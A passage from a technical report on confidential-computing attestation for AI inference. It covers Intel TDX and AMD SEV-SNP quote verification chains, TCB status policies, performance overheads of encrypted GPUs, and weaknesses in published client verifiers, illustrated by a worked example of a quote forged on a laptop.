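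Putting the GPU evidence inside the CPU quote binds the two more tightly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that obtains the NVIDIA report, then embeds it, with information about the machine, in the TDX quote's report data field. That field is too small for the full report, so in practice it must hold a hash. The operator cannot swap in another GPU report after the trust domain has requested the quote, but malicious software could still embed a report from a GPU elsewhere.

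Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common token format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. Their July 2026 draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes an optional claim for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". The claim has three permitted values, one of which is "unknown". A relying party that wants proof that the components are bound must require the value "true" and find out how the verifier established it.

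The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after setup. If someone plugs in another GPU, the old token no longer describes the machine. The draft further assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This assumption does not suit large models well, because a model split across several GPUs has to exchange activations between them constantly.

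Newer hardware could move some of this work out of the guest's software. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU before the GPU gets direct access to the virtual machine's private memory, and the hardware encrypts the connection. On Intel machines, the TDX module controls which private memory the device can reach. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial TDISP support in version 6.19, in February 2026, but that the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver still listed only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell.

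### Several GPUs at once

Confidential computing is no longer limited to one GPU per virtual machine, though older papers and guides often say it is. That limit applied to NVIDIA's first software releases and to the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested.

On Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's announcement of general availability, attestation in this mode also covers the four switch chips that connect the GPUs. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, so someone able to tap those links inside the server might see activations in plaintext.

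Blackwell removes this weakness. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that a confidential virtual machine can have up to eight Blackwell GPUs and that NVLink is encrypted as well. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across an entire rack of Rubin GPUs, the next generation.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing by running each workload with and without it on the same server, which had eight Blackwell B200s and Intel TDX. They didn't measure how long attestation takes, but NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at startup that adds no time to individual requests.

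The table gives the loss in output tokens per second. "Patched" means that the serving software included changes for confidential mode.

| Model | GPUs | Setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 8 | Patched, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | Same | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
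| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched, 32,768 in, 2,048 out, 16 at once | None measurable |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched, 1,024 in, 256 out, 1 to 32 at once | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Unpatched, 16 to 64 at once | 34% to 39% |

Training on eight GPUs ran about 10% to 13% slower, and somewhat worse than that at 8-bit precision.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. One source of delay is the encrypted command channel, because each time the CPU launches a piece of work on the GPU, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. If producing the next token takes n launches, then

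added time per step ≈ n × 12 µs

In a test with Qwen3.5-9B on one GPU, each step took about 185 launches, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording many launches and replaying them as one. The large loss for Qwen3-8B has a different cause. Confidential mode forced the server to wait for each token to be copied back from the GPU before starting the next step, and the patch moves that copy to a separate thread.

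Encrypted NVLink is the other main source of overhead, and software cannot remove it. It reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay of small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The paper reports a bandwidth loss of about 10% for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, but its figures for the all-reduce operation, 156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without, give a loss of 16%. Most of this traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt, so requests with short answers slow down the most.

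Other measurements range more widely. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on Blackwell Ultra B300s and found 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found losses of 13% to 27% on two Blackwell platforms. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential inference and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the overhead. They also attribute the loss to the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU, though they did not measure the overhead of encrypted NVLink.

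*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured overheads of 35% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B on an older H200, with the highest overhead when requests ran one at a time. Allen and colleagues report less than 7% for a model of the same size. A small model finishes each step quickly, so fixed delays take up a larger share of its time, and the serving software can matter more than the chip. An operator who quotes a single overhead figure should say which model, software and answer length it applies to.

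## How is a quote verified up to the chip vendor's root certificate?

A TDX quote normally comes with the attestation public key, a report about the quoting enclave, and the certificates needed to check both. All of this passes through the host, which could have replaced any of it. The verifier therefore has to check each signature in the chain from the quote to a copy of Intel's root certificate that it obtained beforehand. It also needs current collateral from Intel.

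### How a machine certifies its own attestation key

The quoting enclave creates its attestation key on the machine, so Intel certifies that key indirectly. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is unique to the processor or, in a server with several processors, to the whole platform. The machine then uses the PCK to certify the attestation key.

Only one program, the provisioning certification enclave (PCE), can derive the private half of the PCK. According to Intel's library manual, the quoting enclave hashes its attestation public key, puts the hash into an SGX report about itself, and passes the report and the public key to the PCE. The PCE checks the report's MAC, checks that the hash matches the public key, and then signs the report with the PCK.

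The PCK also depends on the version numbers of the machine's firmware and of the PCE. A machine can derive the keys for its current versions and for older ones, but not for newer ones, so a machine with unpatched firmware cannot sign with the key for the patched version. But a patched machine that still uses its old PCK certificate will look out of date until the operator fetches a new one.

Before Intel can issue a PCK certificate for a Xeon Scalable server, the server must be registered, even if it has only one processor. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide for operators, the server's platform keys are sent to Intel encrypted, and Intel uses them to generate the certificate. Intel stores the platform keys if registration is direct, but discards them after deriving the PCK if registration is indirect. The certificate's CachedKeys flag shows whether Intel stored them, so a relying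 party that doesn't want Intel to keep the keys can require the flag to be false.

### The complete check, step by step

The verifier works upward from the quote:

1. **Check the attestation key's signature over the quote.** The signature must match the header and body, using the public key supplied with the quote. Without this check, a forger could take a genuine quote and edit any field, for example by replacing MRTD with the value the customer expects.

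2. **Check the hash of the attestation key.** The quoting enclave's report must contain the SHA-256 hash of the attestation public key, joined to a short string called the authentication data. Without this check, a forger could sign an invented quote with a homemade key, then attach the enclave report and certificates from somebody else's genuine quote. The other signatures would all be valid, but none of them would cover the forger's key.

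3. **Check the PCK's signature over the quoting enclave's report.** Without this check, a forger could write a false enclave report containing the hash of a homemade key and attach a genuine machine's PCK certificate.

4. **Check the certificate chain up to a pinned Intel root.** One of two intermediate authorities, the Processor CA or the Platform CA, signs the PCK certificate, and Intel's root signs the certificate of the intermediate. "Pinned" means that the verifier compares the root with its own stored copy. Without the pin, a forger could create a root, an intermediate and a PCK, copy Intel's names into all three certificates, and send the whole set with the quote.

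5. **Check the revocation lists.** The intermediate authority publishes a signed list of revoked PCK certificates, and the root publishes one for the certificates directly below it. Without this check, somebody who had extracted a key from a chip could go on using it after Intel revoked it. The verifier must also check the signatures on the lists, or a forger could supply an empty one.

6. **Check the identity of the quoting enclave.** Intel publishes a signed description of its quoting enclave. The verifier checks that signature up to the same root, then compares the enclave's signer, product number and settings with the description. Without this check, a forger with a genuine machine could try to run a quoting enclave of their own that signs false quotes.

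7. **Check the TCB information.** Intel signs a list of firmware version levels, called TCB info, for each type of processor. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the list is for TDX and for this processor type, and works out the machine's status. Without this check, a forger could run a genuine machine on old firmware, use a published flaw to break into a trust domain, and still return a correctly signed quote.

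The sender supplies the signature on the quote, the key hash and the signature on the enclave report, so a forger can generate their own keys and make all three consistent. Only the pinned root certificate connects them to Intel. According to Intel, the root certificate of its production service has a fingerprint (a hash that identifies it) beginning 8bd31eb1. Intel also runs a validation service for testing, which uses the same kind of certificates but has a root fingerprint beginning 53f76ef6. A verifier that accepted any root labeled as Intel's could accept a quote from a test system, or from anyone who had put the same label on their own root certificate.

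To check the quoting enclave's settings, the verifier applies a mask that selects the bits to compare. In Intel's sample description, the mask includes the debug bit, and the expected value of that bit is zero. Even a genuine Intel quoting enclave therefore fails the check if it is running in debug mode, where the host could read the attestation key from its memory. The description also lists the enclave's versions, each with a status of UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked.

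A quote that passes all seven checks comes from a quoting enclave that Intel recognizes, on a machine with a known patch level. The verifier must still appraise the quote's measurements, attributes and report data.

### From version numbers to a status

TCB info is a list of levels, ordered from newest to oldest. Each level gives a status and the minimum security version numbers for the parts of the platform. The verifier finds the right list by matching the FMSPC, a six-byte code for the processor type that it reads from the PCK certificate. Without this check, a forger could supply another product's list that has lower minimums but still carries a valid Intel signature.

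The verifier takes 16 SGX component versions, c₁ to c₁₆, and the version of the PCE, p, from the PCK certificate. It takes 16 TDX component versions, t₀ to t₁₅, from the TEE_TCB_SVN field of the quote. The machine meets a level if

cᵢ ≥ Cᵢ for every i, p ≥ P, and tⱼ ≥ Tⱼ for every j

where the capital letters are the level's minimums. The verifier starts at the top of the list, stops at the first level the machine meets, and reads off its status. Every number has to reach its minimum separately, so a very recent version of one component cannot make up for an old version of another.

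Intel gives a sample list with two levels. Both require the same SGX component versions (1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 and then zeros) and the same TDX component versions (2, 0, 1 and then zeros). They differ in the PCE version:

| Level | Minimum PCE version | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | November 10, 2021 | UpToDate |
| 2 | 5 | January 4, 2018 | OutOfDate |

Suppose four machines all have the required SGX component versions but differ in the other numbers:

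| Machine | PCE version | TDX versions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2, 0, 1 | Met | Not needed | UpToDate |
| B | 9 | 2, 0, 1 | Fails, 9 < 11 | Met | OutOfDate |
| C | 4 | 2, 0, 1 | Fails, 4 < 11 | Fails, 4 < 5 | Not supported |
| D | 13 | 1, 0, 1 | Fails, 1 < 2 | Fails, 1 < 2 | Not supported |

Machine D has the newest PCE of the four, but its TDX module is too old for either level. "Not supported" means the machine meets none of the levels on Intel's list, and a verifier should treat that as a failure.

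The TDX module can need a second lookup, depending on its major version, which is given by t₁. If t₁ is 0, the verifier compares all 16 TDX numbers as above. If t₁ is 1 or more, the verifier leaves t₀ and t₁ out of the main comparison and compares t₀ with the levels in a separate list for that major version. Suppose t₀ is 4, t₁ is 1, and the list for major version 1 marks 5 as UpToDate and 4 as OutOfDate. The module is then out of date, even if the rest of the platform is current. A careful verifier acts on the worse of the two results.

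TCB info also gives the expected values of the quote's MRSIGNERSEAM and SEAMATTRIBUTES fields, which are all zeros in the sample.

### What to do with a status in between

Intel defines seven statuses. Only UpToDate and Revoked are easy to act on:

| Status | Meaning | What the relying party must decide |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform meets the newest level in this TCB info | Whether the TCB info itself is recent enough |
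| SWHardeningNeeded | Firmware is current, but the software inside the TEE may need its own fix | Whether the measured software includes the fix |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Firmware is current, but the platform may need a different setting | Whether the setting matters, and how to learn its value |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a required update | Whether to refuse, or to allow time for patching |
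| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks an update and may need a different setting | Whether any grace period should apply, and how to check the setting |
| Revoked | Intel considers the platform untrustworthy | Nothing, since it should refuse |

SWHardeningNeeded means the platform has a flaw that the guest's software must work around, so the relying party has to know that the measured build contains the workaround. For ConfigurationNeeded, the relying party can use the advisory numbers in the TCB info to look up the problem. Sometimes the evidence includes the relevant setting. For example, on multi-processor platforms, Intel's library can report whether simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs two threads, is on. If the evidence doesn't include the setting, the relying party has to take the operator's word for it.

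The OutOfDate status is common after Intel discloses a flaw, because cloud companies need time to patch their machines. A relying party that refuses every such machine may lose its service for weeks. Intel suggests two limited exceptions, both based on the date attached to the level that the machine meets. The relying party can accept an outdated level for a fixed grace period. Or it can pick an advisory that it considers serious and require a date no earlier than that advisory's publication, which means the machine has the fixes for that advisory and all earlier ones. Intel also says that a relying party may choose to accept a machine that lacks only fixes for very minor problems.

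Such rules are easy to get wrong. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide to writing policies for its hosted verifier, includes a sample policy with a seven-month grace period. According to a comment in the code, a platform must have an acceptable status and also be within the grace period, but the code accepts a platform that meets either condition. The surrounding text matches the code, so the comment is probably wrong. But the grace-period rule doesn't check the status, so a revoked platform with a recent date would pass unless the service had already rejected it.

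The seven months also start on the date of the machine's own level, not on the day Intel disclosed the newer flaw. For a machine whose level dates from August 12, 2025, they would end on March 12, 2026. Intel released its next round of fixes on February 10, 2026, so the operator would have had about a month to install them.

Advisory numbers are a weaker basis for a policy than status or date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes an error in its verification library that could leave out advisories about the TDX module. If an advisory was missing, a policy that blocks machines by advisory number would have let the affected machine through. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24, released in late 2025, and says the error did not affect the status or the date.

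The status also depends on Intel entering the right minimums. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel acknowledged that an oversight had made some TCB info too strict. To get the best status, certain machines needed a microcode update delivered through the BIOS, when an update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. That error only caused unnecessary failures, but minimums that were too low would make vulnerable machines look current, and a verifier that followed every step correctly could not detect the mistake.

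Intel also stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities once its servicing lifetime ends. From the next round of fixes onward, Intel no longer gives platforms with that processor any positive result.

### When validly signed collateral is too old

Intel doesn't let production systems request collateral from its servers for every quote. Operators and verifiers have to keep cached copies, which they can use until the date in the nextUpdate field. The Intel operator guide says this is currently 30 days after download.

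The host often runs the cache. It cannot alter the collateral without breaking Intel's signature, but it can withhold a newer copy. Suppose the host downloads TCB info on June 1 and Intel publishes a stricter version on June 2. For the next four weeks the host can supply the June 1 copy, and a verifier will see a valid signature, an unexpired date and a status of UpToDate. The host can also supply an old revocation list to hide that a key has been revoked. A verifier can prevent this by fetching its own collateral, or by setting a maximum age much shorter than 30 days.

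Some collateral lasts longer than the guide implies. The guide includes a hexadecimal sample of the root's revocation list, whose dates run from April 3, 2023 to April 2, 2024. If root lists still last a year, a host could use an old one to hide the revocation of an intermediate certificate for most of that time.

Expiry checks also need a reliable clock. Intel's library takes the current time from the program that calls it, so anyone who controls that program's clock can make expired collateral look current. For verifiers without a trusted clock, Intel recommends comparing the collateral's serial numbers with known recent values.

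Intel's release policy causes a longer delay. When Intel discloses a flaw that needs new firmware, it starts a "TCB recovery" and publishes stricter TCB info. A verifier gets the stricter version immediately only if it requests "early" TCB info. If it requests "standard" or doesn't specify, it gets the older requirements for another 12 months. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel said this would give customers more choice and urged them to make sure they understood the implications.

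TCB recovery 21, which covers out-of-bounds read and write flaws and requires a new TDX module, took effect for "early" requests on February 10, 2026. According to Intel, it applies to "standard" requests from February 10, 2027. Because of this delay, a machine in December 2026 can still run a module with flaws that Intel disclosed ten months earlier and get a status of UpToDate from any verifier that uses the default. UpToDate means that the machine has the updates Intel currently enforces in that version of the TCB info, which may be fewer than Intel has released.

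Both versions are current, unexpired and correctly signed, so a host could give the older one to a verifier that wanted the newer. According to Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, the valid versions used to be at most six weeks apart, but the gap was up to six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Beekman works at Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software and benefits if customers worry about this, but Intel's notices confirm the 12-month gap.

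Beekman says Fortanix raised the issue with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation data numbers, which go up by one with each recovery. TCB info contains the number it was issued under, so a verifier can look up the latest number, set a minimum based on it, and reject TCB info below that minimum. Intel's server supplies every version of TCB info between the "standard" number and the "early" one, which helps a relying party whose operator is partway through patching. The list can also be stale, so the verifier should not rely on the host for it.

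Revocation lists have no "early" and "standard" versions, so the 12-month delay does not apply to them. The main risk with these lists is an old cached copy.

### AMD's chain

AMD's SEV-SNP chain has fewer links because it has no quoting enclave, so the verifier has no attestation key hash to check and no enclave identity to look up. The AMD Root Key, at the top of the chain, signs the certificate of an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key. That key signs the certificate of the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and the VCEK signs the report.

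| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Intel SGX Root CA, also used for TDX | AMD Root Key, one for each processor generation |
| Intermediate | Processor CA or Platform CA | AMD SEV Key |
| Chip-specific key | PCK | VCEK |
| What that key signs | The quoting enclave's report, which contains the attestation key's hash | The attestation report |
| Where firmware versions appear | PCK certificate and quote | VCEK certificate and report |
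| How the verifier judges them | Intel's signed TCB info | Minimums that the relying party sets |

A verifier pins the AMD root for the right processor generation, checks the two certificates below it and the revocation list, and then checks the signature on the report. It also compares the chip identifier and firmware versions in the VCEK certificate with those in the report.

As with Intel's PCK, old firmware cannot produce the VCEK for a newer version. But AMD has no equivalent of Intel's signed list of levels and statuses, so the relying party has to read AMD's security bulletins and turn them into minimum version numbers. A verifier that sets no minimums will accept a correctly signed report from a chip with years-old firmware. The advantage is that the relying party decides when an update becomes compulsory, with no default grace period.

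AMD certifies cloud providers' signing keys through a separate intermediate certificate, so a verifier that supports only the VCEK chain will reject reports signed with those keys.

### Leaving the work to a hosted verifier

A relying party can also send the quote to a service such as Intel Trust Authority or Microsoft Azure Attestation, which verifies it and returns a signed token. As with NVIDIA's service for GPUs, the relying party checks the token's signature and trusts the service to verify the quote and apply any policy correctly.

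The client still needs a trustworthy copy of the service's signing key, for the same reason that a verifier needs a pinned root. It must check that the token has not expired and belongs to its own request. It must also compare the measurements and report data in the token with the values it expects, unless the policy already does so. Without that comparison, a valid token only shows that the service examined some trust domain, which may not be the one the client intended to use.

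A small company has strong reasons to use a hosted verifier. The full check involves several certificate chains, at least two revocation lists, two signed descriptions and a policy for seven statuses, and an error in any of them can go unnoticed for years. A specialist can write the code once and maintain it. The service can also be stricter than a self-run verifier's defaults. According to Intel, Intel Trust Authority applies each TCB recovery as soon as it appears, whereas the default collateral reflects it only after 12 months. The same quote could therefore get OutOfDate from Intel's hosted service and UpToDate from Intel's library on the same day. A customer comparing the two results needs to know which TCB info each one used.

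A separate service can also keep the machine's operator out of the decision. When Cohere registers its measurements with Intel Trust Authority, for example, Intel's service produces the verdict, rather than Cohere or the cloud company. This benefit disappears if one company runs both the machine and the verifier, as Microsoft does when Azure Attestation checks a virtual machine on Azure.

The objection to using a verification service is that the client sees only the conclusions in its token. The signature doesn't show whether the service checked the revocation lists or how old its collateral was. An attacker who steals the signing key, or a government that compels the company to use it, can also obtain a validly signed token for a machine that doesn't exist. Every client of the service would accept such tokens, so the damage would be wider than from one machine's stolen key.

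Using Intel Trust Authority to verify quotes from Intel chips adds limited risk, because a client who relies on TDX already trusts Intel to build its chips honestly and protect its root key. But a company can keep a root key offline, while a token service needs a signing key that is available all day, along with servers, staff and software updates, so trusting Intel to make chips doesn't require trusting it to run a web service day to day.

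Intel says a verifier can itself be attested. Its verification software includes a Quote Verification Enclave, an Intel-signed SGX program that checks quotes in protected memory and issues a report on the result. The SGX version of Intel's library can also verify quotes without the enclave, but Intel (2025) notes in the manual that nobody can cryptographically verify those results. Microsoft says Azure Attestation likewise runs quote verification and token signing inside an SGX enclave, to keep Microsoft's own operations out of the TCB.

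This answers part of the objection. If the client knows which code is in the enclave and that the token-signing key exists only there, an employee with access to the server cannot simply write a false token. But Intel's enclave doesn't give remote clients this assurance by itself. Its report carries only a MAC, so a remote client needs a quote from the verifier and has to run the full chain of signature and collateral checks on it. To do that, the client needs the software that the hosted service was supposed to replace.

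This is still less work than checking every quote locally, because a client, or an auditor acting for many clients, could verify the service once for each signing key and then accept its tokens until the key changes. However, Intel's verification enclave depends on outside inputs. Its caller supplies the time and can supply the collateral, so whoever runs the service could give a correctly attested verifier an old revocation list and a clock set to match. The client would have to see the evaluation data number and the age of the collateral in the result to detect this.

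Relying parties that don't want to use a hosted service or write their own verifier can run existing open-source software. Intel lists its own appraisal engine and Trustee, a component of the Confidential Containers project. Intel's engine keeps the platform policy separate from the trust domain policy, so a company can change its firmware grace period without changing its list of approved software. According to the Intel developer guide, the platform policy can come from the same caching server as the collateral, or the verifier can supply it directly. If the machine's operator runs that server, the relying party should supply the policy itself. Otherwise, the operator could relax the rules for its own machines.

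## What does a check of the quote's structure alone leave unproved?

Structural verification can confirm that every field of a quote holds the expected value, but it provides no evidence that a TEE produced the quote, because it never checks who signed it. Intel publishes the position of every field, and most of the expected values are public too, so a forger needs only the client's nonce and a short program to produce a quote that passes.

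### What the fields can reveal

A structural check catches many honest mistakes. The signed part of a version 4 quote is 632 bytes, so a shorter file is incomplete. The header identifies the TEE type, so a program that expects TDX can reject an SGX quote. The program can also reject a quote if the debug bit is 1, if MRTD or a runtime register has an unexpected value, or if the report data doesn't match the nonce it sent.

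Comparing nonces protects against the reuse of an old but genuine report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a system that lacked this protection before its launch. Its attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed this by including a random value from each connection in the report. The fix works only because the signature covers that value. If the client didn't check the signature, an attacker could write the whole report from scratch without breaking into a TEE.

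### A quote made on a laptop

Suppose a forger controls the server that answers a client and wants to read the client's prompts. The forger has an ordinary laptop without TDX. They download a genuine quote and its event log from an honest service that runs the expected software, and create a key pair. When the client sends its nonce, a short program on the laptop writes the file below. The positions count from zero and are calculated from the field sizes in Intel's specification for version 4.

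| Bytes | Field | What the forger writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Format version | 4 |
| 2–3 | Key type | 2, for a 256-bit key |
| 4–7 | TEE type | 0x81, for TDX |
| 12–27 | Vendor of the quoting enclave | Intel's published identifier |
| 48–63 | TEE_TCB_SVN | Current version numbers |
| 64–111 | MRSEAM | The hash of a current TDX module |
| 168–175 | TD attributes | The genuine value, with the debug bit at 0 |
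| 184–231 | MRTD | The expected measurement |
| 376–567 | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | The genuine values |
| 568–631 | Report data | A hash of the forger's public key and the client's nonce |

A forger who has a genuine quote needs to replace only the report data, which is the last 64 of the 632 signed bytes, and can copy everything else.

The forged file passes every structural test, and the event log passes too because the forger copied it along with the registers. The forger needed no secret knowledge to do this. Customers have to know the measurements to compare them, so presenting the right measurements doesn't prove that a quote is genuine.

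The client then encrypts its prompt with the forger's key. The forger decrypts the prompt, sends it to any available model, keeps a copy, and encrypts the answer for the client. The customer sees a normal conversation, probably next to a message that attestation succeeded.

Checking signatures does not help if the client takes all its keys from the file, because the forger can sign the 632 bytes with their own key and attach certificates they made themselves. The forged file fails the first signature check that traces back to a pinned root.

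The table below gives the main levels of checking. Each level assumes that the program has also done the checks above it.

| Level | What the program establishes | Who could still deceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields parsed and compared | The file has the right format and values | Anyone who can answer the client, using any computer |
| Signature checked against the key supplied with the quote | The file matches what somebody signed | The same people, once they create a key pair |
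| Chain to a pinned root | The chain of signatures leads to Intel | Someone with a revoked key, a rogue quoting enclave or exploitable old firmware |
| Current collateral | Intel recognizes the enclave and firmware and hasn't revoked the key | An operator who runs other software, or turns on debug mode, on genuine hardware |
| Appraisal | The measurements, attributes and report data are acceptable | Someone with a stolen key that Intel hasn't revoked, or an attacker who exploits the approved software |

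Stolen keys are a practical threat. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the WireTap attack, in which researchers extracted a signing key with less than $1,000 of hardware and used it to forge SGX quotes that Intel's library accepted.

The field comparisons in the first row are needed again in the last one. Comparing MRTD with an expected value proves nothing about an unsigned file, but it is essential once the signatures have been verified, because Intel's library leaves that comparison to its caller. A program must therefore verify the signatures and compare the fields on the same bytes. If it verifies the quote but reads the nonce from a separate field in the server's reply, the signature does not authenticate that nonce.

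Some fields in a correctly signed report are less trustworthy than others. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client read the patch level of AMD's firmware from the attestation report, where old firmware under an attacker's control could have put a false number. The client now reads the patch level from the chip's certificate, which AMD signs and the firmware cannot alter, and compares it with minimums in the client's own code.

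### What published clients check

Several companies and independent developers publish example code for checking attested AI services. Much of this code verifies less than the structural checks above, because it reads the server's description of the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* includes a Python script for customers of its TEE-backed models. The script does the following:

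- It sends a random nonce and compares it with a nonce field in the server's reply. It never looks for the nonce in the quote.
- It sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service and requires HTTP status code 200, which means only that the request succeeded. It prints NVIDIA's response but doesn't check the overall result, the signature or the nonce.
- It prints the TDX quote and asks the user to paste it into a website.
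- It compares two 32-byte pieces of the quote, and two of the GPU evidence, with fixed values.
- It checks that the address of the key that signed an answer matches an address the server sent earlier. It never compares either one with the report data.

The script labels the two pieces of the quote MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, which are SGX measurements that a TDX quote doesn't contain. It reads bytes 96 to 127 and 160 to 191. (These positions would be wrong for an SGX quote too, by 16 bytes.) According to Intel's field sizes, the first piece is the end of MRSEAM and the beginning of MRSIGNERSEAM. The second contains SEAMATTRIBUTES, the TD attributes, XFAM and the first 8 of MRTD's 48 bytes. The script therefore happens to reject a quote from a trust domain in debug mode, but it doesn't check the rest of MRTD or any of the runtime registers. An honest server will fail the test if its operator updates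 the TDX module.

To pass the check, a forger would have to repeat the nonce, attach saved GPU evidence that had passed before, and put 64 known bytes in the right places. The script's default address also uses "http" rather than "https", so someone on the network could intercept the request and write the reply.

*Verification Guide*, from the computing provider io.net, has the same weakness with the nonce. It tells customers to compare the start of the returned nonce with the one they sent, and its checklist treats a match as proof that the attestation is fresh. But any server can copy a nonce into its reply, so a match proves freshness only if the nonce is in the signed report data.

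The official example code in Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* doesn't inspect the quote. It requires the "verified" field in the server's reply to be true, the returned nonce to match and a public key to be present, then encrypts the prompt with that key. Venice lists debug mode among the things a client checks, but the example doesn't check it. For production use, Venice recommends "parsing" the quote, which would still be only a structural check.

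Venice is a reseller, so if it checks quotes properly, its "verified" field is evidence about the companies whose machines it uses. But the encryption is also supposed to hide prompts from Venice, and Venice could mark a false attestation as verified and send its own public key with it.

elkimek's *venice-e2ee* describes a community-written JavaScript client that does better. It looks for the nonce and the signing key's address in the quote's report data, rejects debug mode, and compares its results with Venice's verdict. By default it doesn't check the signature chain, the GPU evidence or the code measurements. elkimek discloses these omissions but calls the default checks sufficient for most uses. They are sufficient only for users who trust Venice's server, because the laptop quote would pass the nonce, address and debug-mode checks, and a dishonest server could supply a matching verdict.

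Another client, *venice-e2ee-proxy*, has no code for checking the signature chain. If the user's settings require TDX verification, it refuses to connect. If verification is optional, it continues and records the quote as present but not verified. One of its own tests uses a made-up 632-byte quote that is all zeros except for one byte marking it as TDX, and the proxy accepts this quote in optional mode.

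That proxy also makes two structural errors. First, it compares the key with a separate report data field in the server's reply, if there is one, instead of with the quote's own bytes. Second, it ignores the format version. Version 5 adds six bytes before the body, which moves the debug bit from byte 168 to byte 174. In a version 5 quote, byte 168 is part of SEAMATTRIBUTES and is normally zero, so the proxy would conclude that debug mode was off even if it was on.

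### Gaps in verifiers that do check signatures

A program can verify most of the chain and still skip one signature, as happened in dcap-qvl, Phala's open-source library for verifying SGX and TDX quotes. DCAP (Data Center Attestation Primitives) is Intel's system for generating and verifying quotes.

According to *CVE-2026-22696 Detail*, a January 26, 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the library downloaded Intel's description of the quoting enclave, with its signature and certificates, but never checked the signature. An attacker could therefore supply a false description that approved a rogue enclave, and the library would accept whatever that enclave signed. The library also did not enforce the rules for the quoting enclave's own report, so even an authentic description might not have stopped the attack.

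GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Version 0.3.9 fixed it by checking the signature and comparing the enclave's signer, product number and version with the description. Users who didn't upgrade had no workaround. *PYSEC-2026-326*, an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, lists Python releases from 0.1.0 to 0.3.8 as affected and credits Rahul Saxena with finding the flaw.

The laptop quote would probably still have failed, because the NVD entry doesn't mention any problem with the check of Intel's certificate chain. The attacker would have needed a genuine Intel machine to certify the rogue enclave's key. That is much harder to get than a laptop, but a dishonest operator already has such machines.

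A similar gap can arise when a verifier relies on another company's verdict. NVIDIA's service and Intel Trust Authority return their verdicts as signed tokens. A program that reads a token without checking its signature checks only the structure of the verdict. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests AI services daily, listed as a known limitation that Phala's private-ai-verifier decoded both companies' tokens with signature checking turned off, and that the dashboard had inherited the problem.

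Decoding a JSON Web Token (JWT) without verifying it is a well-known programming mistake. The source-code scanner Semgrep has a rule for it, *python.jwt.security.unverified-jwt-decode.unverified-jwt-decode*, which warns that somebody could have tampered with the token.

How much this matters depends on where the token came from. According to Phala's *Confidential Service Verifier Python SDK*, which describes the same tool, users who want Intel's verdict supply their own Intel API key. If the tool contacts Intel directly, an attacker would have to break the encrypted connection to replace the token, but if the token came through the inference provider, the provider could forge it.

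The tool's output doesn't show any of this. Its main result, "model_verified", is true in a sample for the provider Tinfoil even though the nonce and the signing address are both empty. That sample gives a user no evidence that the quote was new and no key to use for encryption.

### Why developers take the shortcut

A genuine quote passes both a structural check and a full one, so a developer who tests only with genuine quotes can't tell the two checks apart. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, or feeding a system malicious input to see whether it misbehaves. The laptop quote is a good negative test for any verifier. A second version, with a homemade signature and certificates, would catch a verifier that doesn't pin the root.

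Full verification also takes more work, because the program has to fetch Intel's collateral, check it and keep it up to date. In a web browser, the page has to include the extra code, and according to elkimek, the optional full verifier adds about 500 kilobytes. That is a lot for a small web page, but a poor reason to skip the check in a desktop program or on a server.

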